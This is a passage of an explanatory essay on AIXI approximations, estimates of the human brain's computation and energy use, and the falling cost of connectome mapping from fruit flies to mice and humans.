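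The test problems were small games. In Tiger, the agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It can first listen, which loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points and finding the tiger loses 100, so a good player listens more than once. In the extended version, the agent starts seated and must listen while sitting, then stand up before opening a door. Kuhn poker uses three cards, and the opponent played a strategy that no player can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it. In noughts and crosses, the opponent moved at random.

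The agent started each game without knowing the rules. The table shows how much experience and computation it needed to play at or near the best possible level, and its average reward per move.

| Game | Moves of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
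| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

These are good scores. The best possible average at Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.06. A win at noughts and crosses is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 points a move. The agent also did at least as well as two other learning programs on every game where Veness and colleagues could compare them. But it needed half a million moves to learn noughts and crosses against an opponent that wasn't trying to win, and five million to learn Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

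Better planning made surprisingly little difference. Veness and colleagues tried a much cruder planner, which simulated random play after each possible first move. It scored the same or only slightly lower on seven of the eight games. On Extended Tiger, where the order of actions matters, it scored −0.97, compared with 3.97 for the original planner. The researchers suspect that most of their games were too simple for planning several steps ahead to help much.

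The agent's hardest test was Pac-Man, which has about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent could sense only nearby walls, ghosts in a direct line of sight, and food that it could see or smell. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. One likely reason is its short memory. Its model used at most the last 96 bits, and each move took up 26 bits, so it could not use anything from more than four moves earlier.

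Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, because a large tree needs a prohibitive amount of experience. They also had to make the agent explore at random, because calculating the best way to explore, as AIXI does, was intractable for all but unrealistically short plans. Their experiments show that AIXI can inspire a working learner, but that learner is no longer universal, and its speed comes from a compression method that engineers had developed for other purposes.

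### Neural networks as approximations

More recent attempts replace the trees with neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical weights. These networks are connected to Solomonoff induction through compression. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability $p$, a compression program can store that symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Companies train language models mainly by reducing the total number of bits needed to store a huge amount of text this way. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains, Delétang and colleagues argued in 2024 that language modelling is therefore equivalent to compression.

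A language model approximates the predictive half of AIXI and leaves out the search through programs. It also treats simplicity differently, because Solomonoff induction penalises an explanation for every bit of its length, whereas the usual training measure counts only errors and ignores the size of the model. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proposes training objectives that also penalise the length of the network's description. It relates the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to programs for a Turing machine, and uses this relation to prove that the objectives approach the best possible compression in the limit.

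Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data by running random programs on a universal machine, then trained several kinds of network to predict the programs' output (work also summarised in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*). A network that predicted this data as well as possible would be carrying out Solomonoff induction, since each program appears in the data in proportion to its weight. Transformers did better than the other networks, although they struggled with sequences of unfamiliar lengths, perhaps because of how they encode position. The method is appealing because the search is done only once, during training, and each prediction then takes little computation.

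Training of this kind runs into the same exponential growth. A program of 100 bits turns up about once in $2^{100}$ random samples, so it will almost certainly never appear in the training data. The network can still do well if what it learns from short programs carries over to longer ones, but this isn't guaranteed. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much harm an imperfect approximation can do, and finds that it can be severe in environments with a small prior probability. This is because a small average error can hide a large error on a rare source. If one source supplies a thousandth of the data, a network's predictions could be 10 bits worse than the ideal on that source and match the ideal everywhere else, and they would still be only 0.01 bits worse on average.

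Language models avoid this problem because people, rather than random programs, wrote most of their training data. Complicated sources such as legal arguments and recipes are common on the internet but would be extremely rare in the output of a universal machine. Training on text probably works in large part because the model can learn from structure that human brains have already put into it, an advantage that does not depend on universality.

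Researchers disagree about whether language models resemble Solomonoff induction in any deeper sense. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that they do. They point out that a language model is a Turing machine, because even its random choices come from a deterministic number generator. They also found that additional training helps more when it uses examples on which the model did badly, as one would expect if those examples changed its beliefs the most. But this is weak evidence, because almost any learner has more to gain from examples it gets wrong. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite, and holds that self-improving AI will need to construct symbolic models. The digits of pi illustrate the difference between Shannon compression and Solomonoff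 induction. A compressor that relies on how often symbols follow one another cannot detect the pattern in the digits, but a short program can generate them all.

An agent needs planning and decision-making as well as prediction. Genewein and colleagues think the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's work, with the other two added on top. They leave open how closely today's AI agents match this design, and note that current models are still weak at learning continuously, handling very long tasks and planning reliably.

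The recent theoretical agents don't fill this gap. AIQI, from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, still averages over an unlimited class of predictors, while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalize AIXI without reducing the computation it needs.

### Did AIXI reduce intelligence to engineering?

Hutter claims in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that he has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". He admits that this may only have shifted the problem to another level, and that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing universality will almost certainly be very difficult.

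The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* rejected such claims by comparing AIXI to an abstract Turing machine and real intelligence to a supercomputer. It added that a computer's ability in principle to simulate any physical process doesn't enable anyone to upload their mind. The essay is right that an abstract definition doesn't produce a working system, but its comparison is too favorable to AIXI. Turing described his machine in 1936, and engineers had a working electronic stored-program computer by 1948. Apart from the infinite tape, an ordinary computer does what Turing's machine does. Hutter published AIXI in 2000, and 26 years later nobody has a practical algorithm that does what AIXI does.

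Adding a planet's worth of computing power would not make either AIXItl or Monte Carlo AIXI superhuman. In a later online debate, a defender of AIXI claimed that anyone could already download an inefficient, subhuman AGI, meaning Monte Carlo AIXI, and that it needed only this much extra computing power to become superhuman. AIXItl would exhaust the universe's computing capacity before it had tried every program of 50 bytes. Monte Carlo AIXI would also run short of experience, which extra processors don't supply. A black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels can take $2^{1000}$ different forms, and a tree that treated each as a separate context would need repeated observations of each one.

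The defender also made a more moderate claim, that AIXI had turned a vague philosophical problem into a problem of efficiency, which researchers would solve over years or decades, as physicists had turned quantum theory into everyday technology. A critic replied that one can "solve" anything by writing a loop that goes through every possibility. By that standard, the critic argued, raising the dead is also just an engineering problem, because a program that runs every possible brain would include the right one.

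The critic is right about the computation required, but the joke is unfair to Hutter in one respect. A loop through all possible brains has no way to recognise the dead person's brain, because the information that would identify it is gone. AIXItl can choose among programs, because it compares them by the rewards they can prove they will earn. Hutter himself calls running every program a well-known elementary idea, and says that his contribution was the rule for choosing among them. AIXI therefore gives "best" a precise meaning, which the loop through brains lacks. But what the defender calls "efficiency" is the whole difference between a usable program and one that would not finish before the universe ends. Getting from one to the other is most of the problem of AI. The physicists' example offers little reassurance, because engineers can calculate what quantum theory predicts.

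*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that no design process available to people is likely to produce a predictor much better than Solomonoff induction with the same background information. This gives some support to the idea that the theory at least has the right target. But the comparison doesn't limit the computation Solomonoff induction may use, so it doesn't help engineers choose between two designs they have enough computation to run.

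The best argument for AIXI in the debate was that predicting sequences gives researchers a score to improve. That argument has held up rather well, since companies have made large advances by building bigger and bigger predictors of text and measuring their errors. Those advances also make one critic's remark that scaling up a crude AI "has never happened" look dated. It is harder to credit AIXI, because the measure is older than the theory. Claude Shannon used prediction to estimate the information in printed English in 1951, thirteen years before Solomonoff published his main papers on induction.

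## What does the brain prove about efficient general intelligence?

No computer could run AIXItl at a useful size, but a human brain learns languages, trades and card games on about the power of a dim light bulb. The fourth premise of the argument for a cheap theory rests on this contrast. The brain serves as an *existence proof*, a real example showing that something is possible but not how to make it. How much the brain proves depends on how much computation it does, which nobody can measure directly.

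### The measured figures

Carlsmith (2020) collected the relevant measurements for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts.

Adult human brains weigh about 1 to 2 kilograms. Researchers count the neurons by grinding brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that came from neurons and counting a small sample. Azevedo and colleagues reported in 2009 that an adult man's brain has 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion, and about as many other cells.

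A neuron signals by firing, or sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses are harder to count than neurons because only an electron microscope can show them and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ in the whole brain.

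Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but electrodes in living brains usually record between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. These recordings may overstate the average firing rate, since researchers notice active neurons more easily than quiet ones. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may hardly ever fire.

The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. In 2003, Peter Lennie estimated how much energy each spike uses and calculated that the human cortex could sustain an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. By his estimate, an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

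Physiologists calculate the brain's power from its oxygen consumption, which they measure by comparing the oxygen in the blood entering and leaving the brain. An adult brain takes up about 50 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and burning glucose releases about 20 joules for each millilitre of oxygen used. This comes to about 1,000 joules a minute, or 17 watts, which most authors round up to 20.

### Counting spikes at synapses

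Carlsmith's main method estimates the FLOP/s a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to do the same tasks. It starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. He uses average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, mainly because of the energy figures. Multiplying those rates by $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ arrivals a second.

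The next step is to estimate how much arithmetic each arriving spike needs. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can do this with one addition. The numbers need not be very precise, since most estimates of how finely the brain distinguishes such quantities are below 7 bits. But the channels that a spike opens take time to close, and the exact shape of the response may affect when the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith uses an upper figure of 100 FLOP to leave room for other complications.

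The two ends of his range are therefore:

$$10^{14}\times 0.1\times 1=10^{13}\ \text{FLOP/s}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{15}\times 1\times 100=10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of synapses contributes a factor of 10, the firing rate another 10, and the arithmetic per spike the remaining 100. Better microscopes and electrodes could narrow the first two. The arithmetic per spike is harder to estimate because it depends on which processes at a synapse matter for thinking.

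The calculation also assumes that a synapse requires no computation when no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse each millisecond, which takes $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second. Carlsmith considers these extra updates an engineering matter and leaves them out of his estimate. He guesses that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, takes about as much computation as ordinary signalling, but calls this one of his largest uncertainties. He expects the brain's other cells to add little. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

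### How much detail is enough?

A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. Neuroscientists have models of this at many levels of complexity. The table shows roughly how much computing power such models would need for the whole brain. All the figures come from Carlsmith's report, which takes the last one from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

| How the computer models the brain | FLOP/s |
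|---|---|
| Each neuron as a simple unit of an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | $10^{13}$ |
| Each neuron with a simplified model of spiking (Izhikevich) | $10^{15}$ |
| Each neuron with equations for the ions crossing its membrane (Hodgkin–Huxley) | $10^{17}$ |
| Each neuron as a seven-layer artificial network | $10^{21}$ |
| Each neuron with its branches in detail | $10^{24}$ (very rough) |
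| The random behaviour of single molecules | $10^{43}$ |

In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained the seven-layer network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. It succeeded, but it needed about 10 million FLOP for each millisecond. If every neuron does that much useful computation, most of the lower estimates are far too low. But in 2018 Ujfalussy and colleagues had imitated a detailed model of another type of cortical neuron with more than 90% accuracy, just by adding up its inputs and applying one nonlinear function. Nobody knows how closely the detailed models in either study match real neurons.

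Researchers can't determine how much biological detail a model of a neuron needs by testing whether the model performs the neuron's function, because for most of the brain they don't know what that function is. According to Carlsmith, experts' answers depend heavily on whether they assume, until shown otherwise, that a simple model is adequate or that all the biological detail matters.

A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and send about 10. These low rates don't prove that neurons are simple, as some experts think they do, because a short input can require a long calculation. Factoring one RSA number of only about 800 bits took computers the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core. Still, nothing suggests that neurons do anything of this kind.

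Carlsmith thinks that using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for every neuron would be more than enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. Participants at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation leaned towards levels of detail that require between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP/s. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people who want to emulate a particular brain have a reason to copy details that a machine doing the same tasks could omit.

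### Artificial networks and energy limits

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to find a part whose work a computer can already do, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's work with a billion calculations a second, and that the whole brain does about 100,000 times as much, or $10^{14}$. In 2019 Eric Drexler compared networks for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with parts of the brain that do similar things, and concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the whole brain. These estimates don't require knowing which biological details matter, but they assume that the rest of the brain resembles the part already matched. The retina may be unusual, and recent network models of its cells take far more computation than Moravec estimated. The research group AI Impacts instead compared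 the brain's internal communication with that of existing computers, and got $10^{16}$ to $3\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

Physics also suggests an upper limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, so that afterwards the cell contains no trace of its old value. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. The minimum energy for each bit is

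$$E=kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. (Carlsmith quotes a limit of about $2\times10^{22}$ from Sandberg, who used a value for the energy less than half as large.)

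If a computer needed one FLOP to reproduce each erasure, $7\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. It would probably need fewer, since one FLOP can reproduce several erasures. But the argument isn't conclusive, because simulating a process can take a lot of arithmetic even when the process uses hardly any energy. For example, no computer could track every molecule in a glass of still water, although the water consumes no power.

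Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than $10^{21}$. He warns that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures. Even so, hardware of about the right speed already existed in 2020, when a chip that cost about $10,000 performed $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer, at about $1 billion, performed $4\times10^{17}$.

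### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

If the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ simple operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses $2\times10^{-14}$ joules. Adding two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases about 8 bits, which takes at least $2.4\times10^{-20}$ joules. On these figures, the brain uses roughly 800,000 times the minimum energy. Across Carlsmith's range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second, the factor falls from about 80 million to about 8,000. Yudkowsky has similarly claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the limit.

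In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that this comparison is misleading and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical efficiency limit for a machine of its size. He estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts and makes three claims about how that energy must be used.

- A switch operating at Landauer's minimum would make errors about half the time. A reliable one needs about 50 times as much energy per bit.
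- Wires waste energy along their whole length. Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which costs one reliable bit of energy whenever a bit passes. For all the fibres in the brain this adds up to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
- Synapses add and multiply using varying amounts of electric charge. To match the precision of 8-bit arithmetic, a synapse has to move about 100,000 charged particles, which takes another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

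Cannell also uses energy to explain why the brain is slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while computer chips switch about a billion times. An artificial brain built from the same kind of parts and running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts. When energy is limited, a huge memory and a slow clock are therefore better.

Cannell argues that if brains are close to the best possible design, efficient AGI will have to resemble them, and people who want to build it safely should learn how brains work.

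*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects all three claims as statements about physics. A machine may need more than Landauer's minimum energy to store a bit reliably, but only that minimum has to become heat, and the machine can in principle recover the rest. Moving a bit takes no energy in principle, as when a hard drive drifts through space carrying its data. Optical links and superconductors already carry signals with very little loss. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with amounts of charge. The essay puts the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally at less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's method.

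Cannell replied that computers that recover their energy may never be practical and that almost nobody is working on them, but he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification he may be right, though his calculation is less secure than it looks. He assumes 8-bit precision when calculating the energy synapses use, yet he says most synapses are considerably less precise, and the energy required rises steeply with precision. Few people had examined his physics, and one admirer who could not judge it offered a prize for checking it, in a post titled *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*.

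Landauer's limit therefore doesn't show that the brain is nearly optimal. Cannell gives evidence that a machine with familiar kinds of wires and switches would struggle to do the same operations on much less power, but he says less about whether intelligence requires those operations. His best example is vision. People can recognise a complex scene in between a tenth of a second and a second, which leaves time for only about a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next, so the brain can't be wasting many steps. This speed doesn't show how many neurons each step needs. Cannell himself says it is difficult to draw strong conclusions about the efficiency of the brain's circuits.

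### Matching the function instead of the neurons

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), thinks a machine could do the brain's work with far fewer operations than simulating the brain's neurons would take. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. If it instead simulated every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, it would get the same answer but take at least thousands of times as long.

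Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its hardware perfectly had trouble running games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, people had played the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that imitated the console only roughly. The near-perfect version needed a processor about 120 times as fast as the rough one.

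His estimate for the brain starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes. He prefers $10^{14}$ synapses to $10^{15}$, because the higher figure seems to treat all neurons like the large, densely connected ones in the cortex, and he prefers one FLOP per spike. He would then divide the total by perhaps 100, because running the brain's learning algorithm should take less computation than simulating the cells that run it. He concludes that $10^{14}$ FLOP/s is a very cautious upper limit, and gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

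Byrnes admits that he has no justification for the factor of 100. His examples show that such savings happen, but in both, somebody already knew what the original machine was doing. Programmers could ignore most of the console's circuits because they knew what its processor and graphics chip were supposed to do. Similar savings for the brain would require knowing its learning algorithm or inventing an equally good one. His forecast assumes this has happened, since it applies to a time about three years after the method becomes widely known. If he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, he thinks the most likely reason is that AI researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with more computation.

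A comparison with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives him some independent support. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex does similar work with language and concepts, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. At $10^{14}$ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, a thought would take $3\times10^{12}$ FLOP. He estimates that one step of GPT-3, including the computation for learning from it, takes $3\times10^{11}$ FLOP, a tenth as much. The usual method of counting gives about $10^{12}$ FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Either way, existing software does not seem far less efficient than the brain, if a step of GPT-3 is comparable to a thought.

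Byrnes's estimate is compatible with Landauer's limit. Performing $10^{14}$ 8-bit additions a second would take at least 2.4 millionths of a watt, and a gaming PC uses hundreds of watts. But this isn't evidence for his estimate, because the limit allows almost any estimate anyone has proposed. Byrnes also objects to inferring how much computation the brain does from how much power it uses, because a nerve fibre uses energy just to carry a signal.

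Byrnes and Cannell are closer on the brain's speed than their conclusions suggest. Cannell criticises Carlsmith for giving weight to too many poorly informed estimates. Cannell's own figures are $2\times10^{14}$ synapses, one spike every two seconds and one to ten operations per spike. This gives $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ operations a second, and the lower end of that range equals Byrnes's upper limit.

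They disagree much more about memory. Cannell allows about 5 bits for each synapse, or $10^{15}$ bits (more than 100 terabytes) in all. He estimates that a network that size would fill the memory of about 1,000 graphics processors from 2021, although one of them could do the arithmetic. Byrnes first put the useful contents of an adult brain at 10 gigabytes at most, the amount a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new figure exceeds the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, but he kept his overall forecast. Nobody knows how much of what synapses store is useful knowledge, so the hardware needed for one artificial brain could range from a few graphics cards to a room full of them.

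### What the existence proof covers

The brain shows that general intelligence can fit into about 1.4 kilograms, run on about 20 watts and develop in about 20 years, the time in which a newborn can become a competent engineer. It works at body temperature and needs no rare materials. The instructions for growing it are fairly short, since the whole human genome contains only about 750 megabytes of information. However, this proof applies to a brain that has a body, parents and teachers, because a child alone in an empty room would learn very little with the same 20 watts.

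The brain does not show the minimum resources that general intelligence requires. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but not whether fewer would do. Brains also have to do things that an engineered system doesn't, such as process smells, grow from a single cell and repair themselves. And people haven't been doing science long enough for their brains to have evolved for it.

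The brain does not prove that silicon can match it. Carlsmith shares the usual assumption that a sufficiently powerful computer could do the same tasks. Matching the brain's power consumption too would be harder. Cannell estimates that with 2021 processors, each artificial brain would need up to 1 kilowatt, even if 1,000 copies shared the same machines. That is 50 times what a brain uses, but at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost only 15 cents an hour. A machine could therefore be much less efficient than a brain and still be cheap to run.

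The existence proof helps least with finding the design. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) finds that the argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because evolution did so without foresight overlooks a selection effect. Suppose intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a trillion, and the universe is large enough for it to appear somewhere in either case. Everyone who asks how hard it was to evolve intelligence lives on a planet where it happened. They would see the same thing whether it was easy or very lucky, so their existence is weak evidence that it was easy.

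Other animals provide better evidence, because people could have existed without them. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, and it had at most a simple nervous system. Both lines later evolved large brains and flexible behaviour, which suggests that this stretch of evolution did not require extreme luck. But the comparison doesn't show how hard it was for the shared ancestor to evolve. It also doesn't show how hard it was to get from a clever animal to one that does mathematics, because only the human line did so.

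Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evidence of this kind can answer the objection wholly or in part. How far it does so depends on the unsettled philosophical question of whether one's own existence favours theories on which there are more observers. If it does, human existence supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, though "easily" here means given a whole planet of animals for natural selection to act on.

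## What would it cost to understand the brain well enough?

The brain already contains an efficient design for general intelligence, so the obvious way to get one is to find out how the brain works. Neuroscience has spent billions of dollars without fully explaining this, which is the second premise of the argument for a cheap theory. But that spending doesn't tell us what a brain-first route would cost, because much of the money so far has gone to other things, and the cost depends on whether builders need the brain's full wiring, its learning algorithm or only its function.

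### What the big programmes bought

The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The project ended in September 2023 without doing so. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), it received €607 million of a promised €1 billion. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting the project's management and direction, and the following year its board disbanded the three-person executive committee, which included Markram.

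The Human Brain Project's money did buy useful things. Researchers made an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a map of part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons. They also began a trial at 11 French hospitals to test whether computer models of patients' brains can improve epilepsy surgery. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications. But Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who took part, complained that he could see only "bits of the brain".

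The United States started its BRAIN Initiative at about the same time, mainly to develop tools for measuring the brain. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Why is The BRAIN Initiative® needed?* puts the program's awards at about $1.3 billion by the end of 2019. The yearly budget reached $680 million in 2023 and fell to $321 million in 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget was due to drop by $195 million because a special ten-year fund was ending. If the 2026 budget was $429 million, the amount The Transmitter found in the bill then before Congress, the budgets for 2022 to 2026 add up to about $2.5 billion. Including the awards through 2019 and the budgets for 2020 and 2021, the total is probably between $4 billion and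 $5 billion.

Both programmes funded broad brain research, and neither was designed to find the brain's learning algorithm as cheaply as possible, so their budgets are a poor guide to the cost of AGI. An engineer who wanted only the algorithm could have skipped the epilepsy trial and much of the atlas, though perhaps not the new tools.

### A fly and a cubic millimetre of mouse

Connectome projects have a more definite goal, so their costs are easier to work out. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces the neurons from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two into one, so people have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading.

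In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images for it, is now working to bring the technology to other areas of biology. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and partners. *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026) says this map has 125 million connections, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million. The two probably count differently, since one neuron often touches another at many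 points.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published the largest mammalian brain map so far. More than 150 scientists worked for seven years on one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* (2025). They recorded neurons while the mouse watched films, then cut the tissue into about 25,000 slices and traced the wiring. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The volume is 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Other researchers have imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

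### The price of a whole mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Most of the cost would be proofreading, which *Scaling up connectomics*, Wellcome's report, estimates would take about 100,000 person-years.

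Even Wellcome's figure may be too low. Maximilian Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), says proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million person-years. Wellcome's figure works out to less than three hours per neuron, which is enough only if most neurons are much easier to proofread.

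Three newer methods could reduce these costs. *Expansion microscopy* soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells until the brain is up to twenty times its normal size. Cheap light microscopes can then show details that once needed an electron microscope. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes each neuron produce a random combination of proteins, which coloured stains reveal. With 18 proteins there are $2^{18}=262{,}144$ possible combinations, so neighbouring neurons rarely look alike and software is less likely to confuse them. Google's PATHFINDER addresses the same problem in ordinary grey images. It is trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons and rejects joins that would give a neuron an implausible shape. Schons says it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

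The table applies these savings to Wellcome's estimates. The estimates and the savings on the first two steps come from *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024).

| Step | Wellcome's estimate | Claimed saving | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times | $30 million |
| Lining up images and tracing | $800 million | 10 to 100 times | $8–80 million |
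| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 80 times | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | about $130–370 million |

Schons gives two figures for a first mouse map, $100 million and the "low hundreds of millions". The table supports the second but leaves out storage. Payne says that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so the software would have to compress them as they arrive. Payne works for E11 Bio, which has an interest in optimistic forecasts, and nobody has yet achieved all these savings together on a whole mouse brain. Still, even half of the projected fall from around $10 billion to a few hundred million would be remarkable within three years of the original estimate.

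### From fly to mouse to human

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm, in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons gives a rough estimate of the cost of mapping a larger brain.

| Brain | Neurons | At $100 each | At $1 each |
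|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to get the price down to about one cent per neuron.

The table understates the cost of mapping larger brains, because their neurons are bigger and more branched. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has about 6,500 times the volume, so there is 13 times as much tissue to image for every neuron. Schons allows for some of this. He expects that once software does nearly all the proofreading, mapping another fly brain will cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a first mouse brain a few hundred million and a first human brain about a hundred billion, or roughly 1,000 times more at each step. That factor looks a little low for the step from mouse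 to human, since the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons and nearly 3,000 times the volume.

### What a wiring map leaves out

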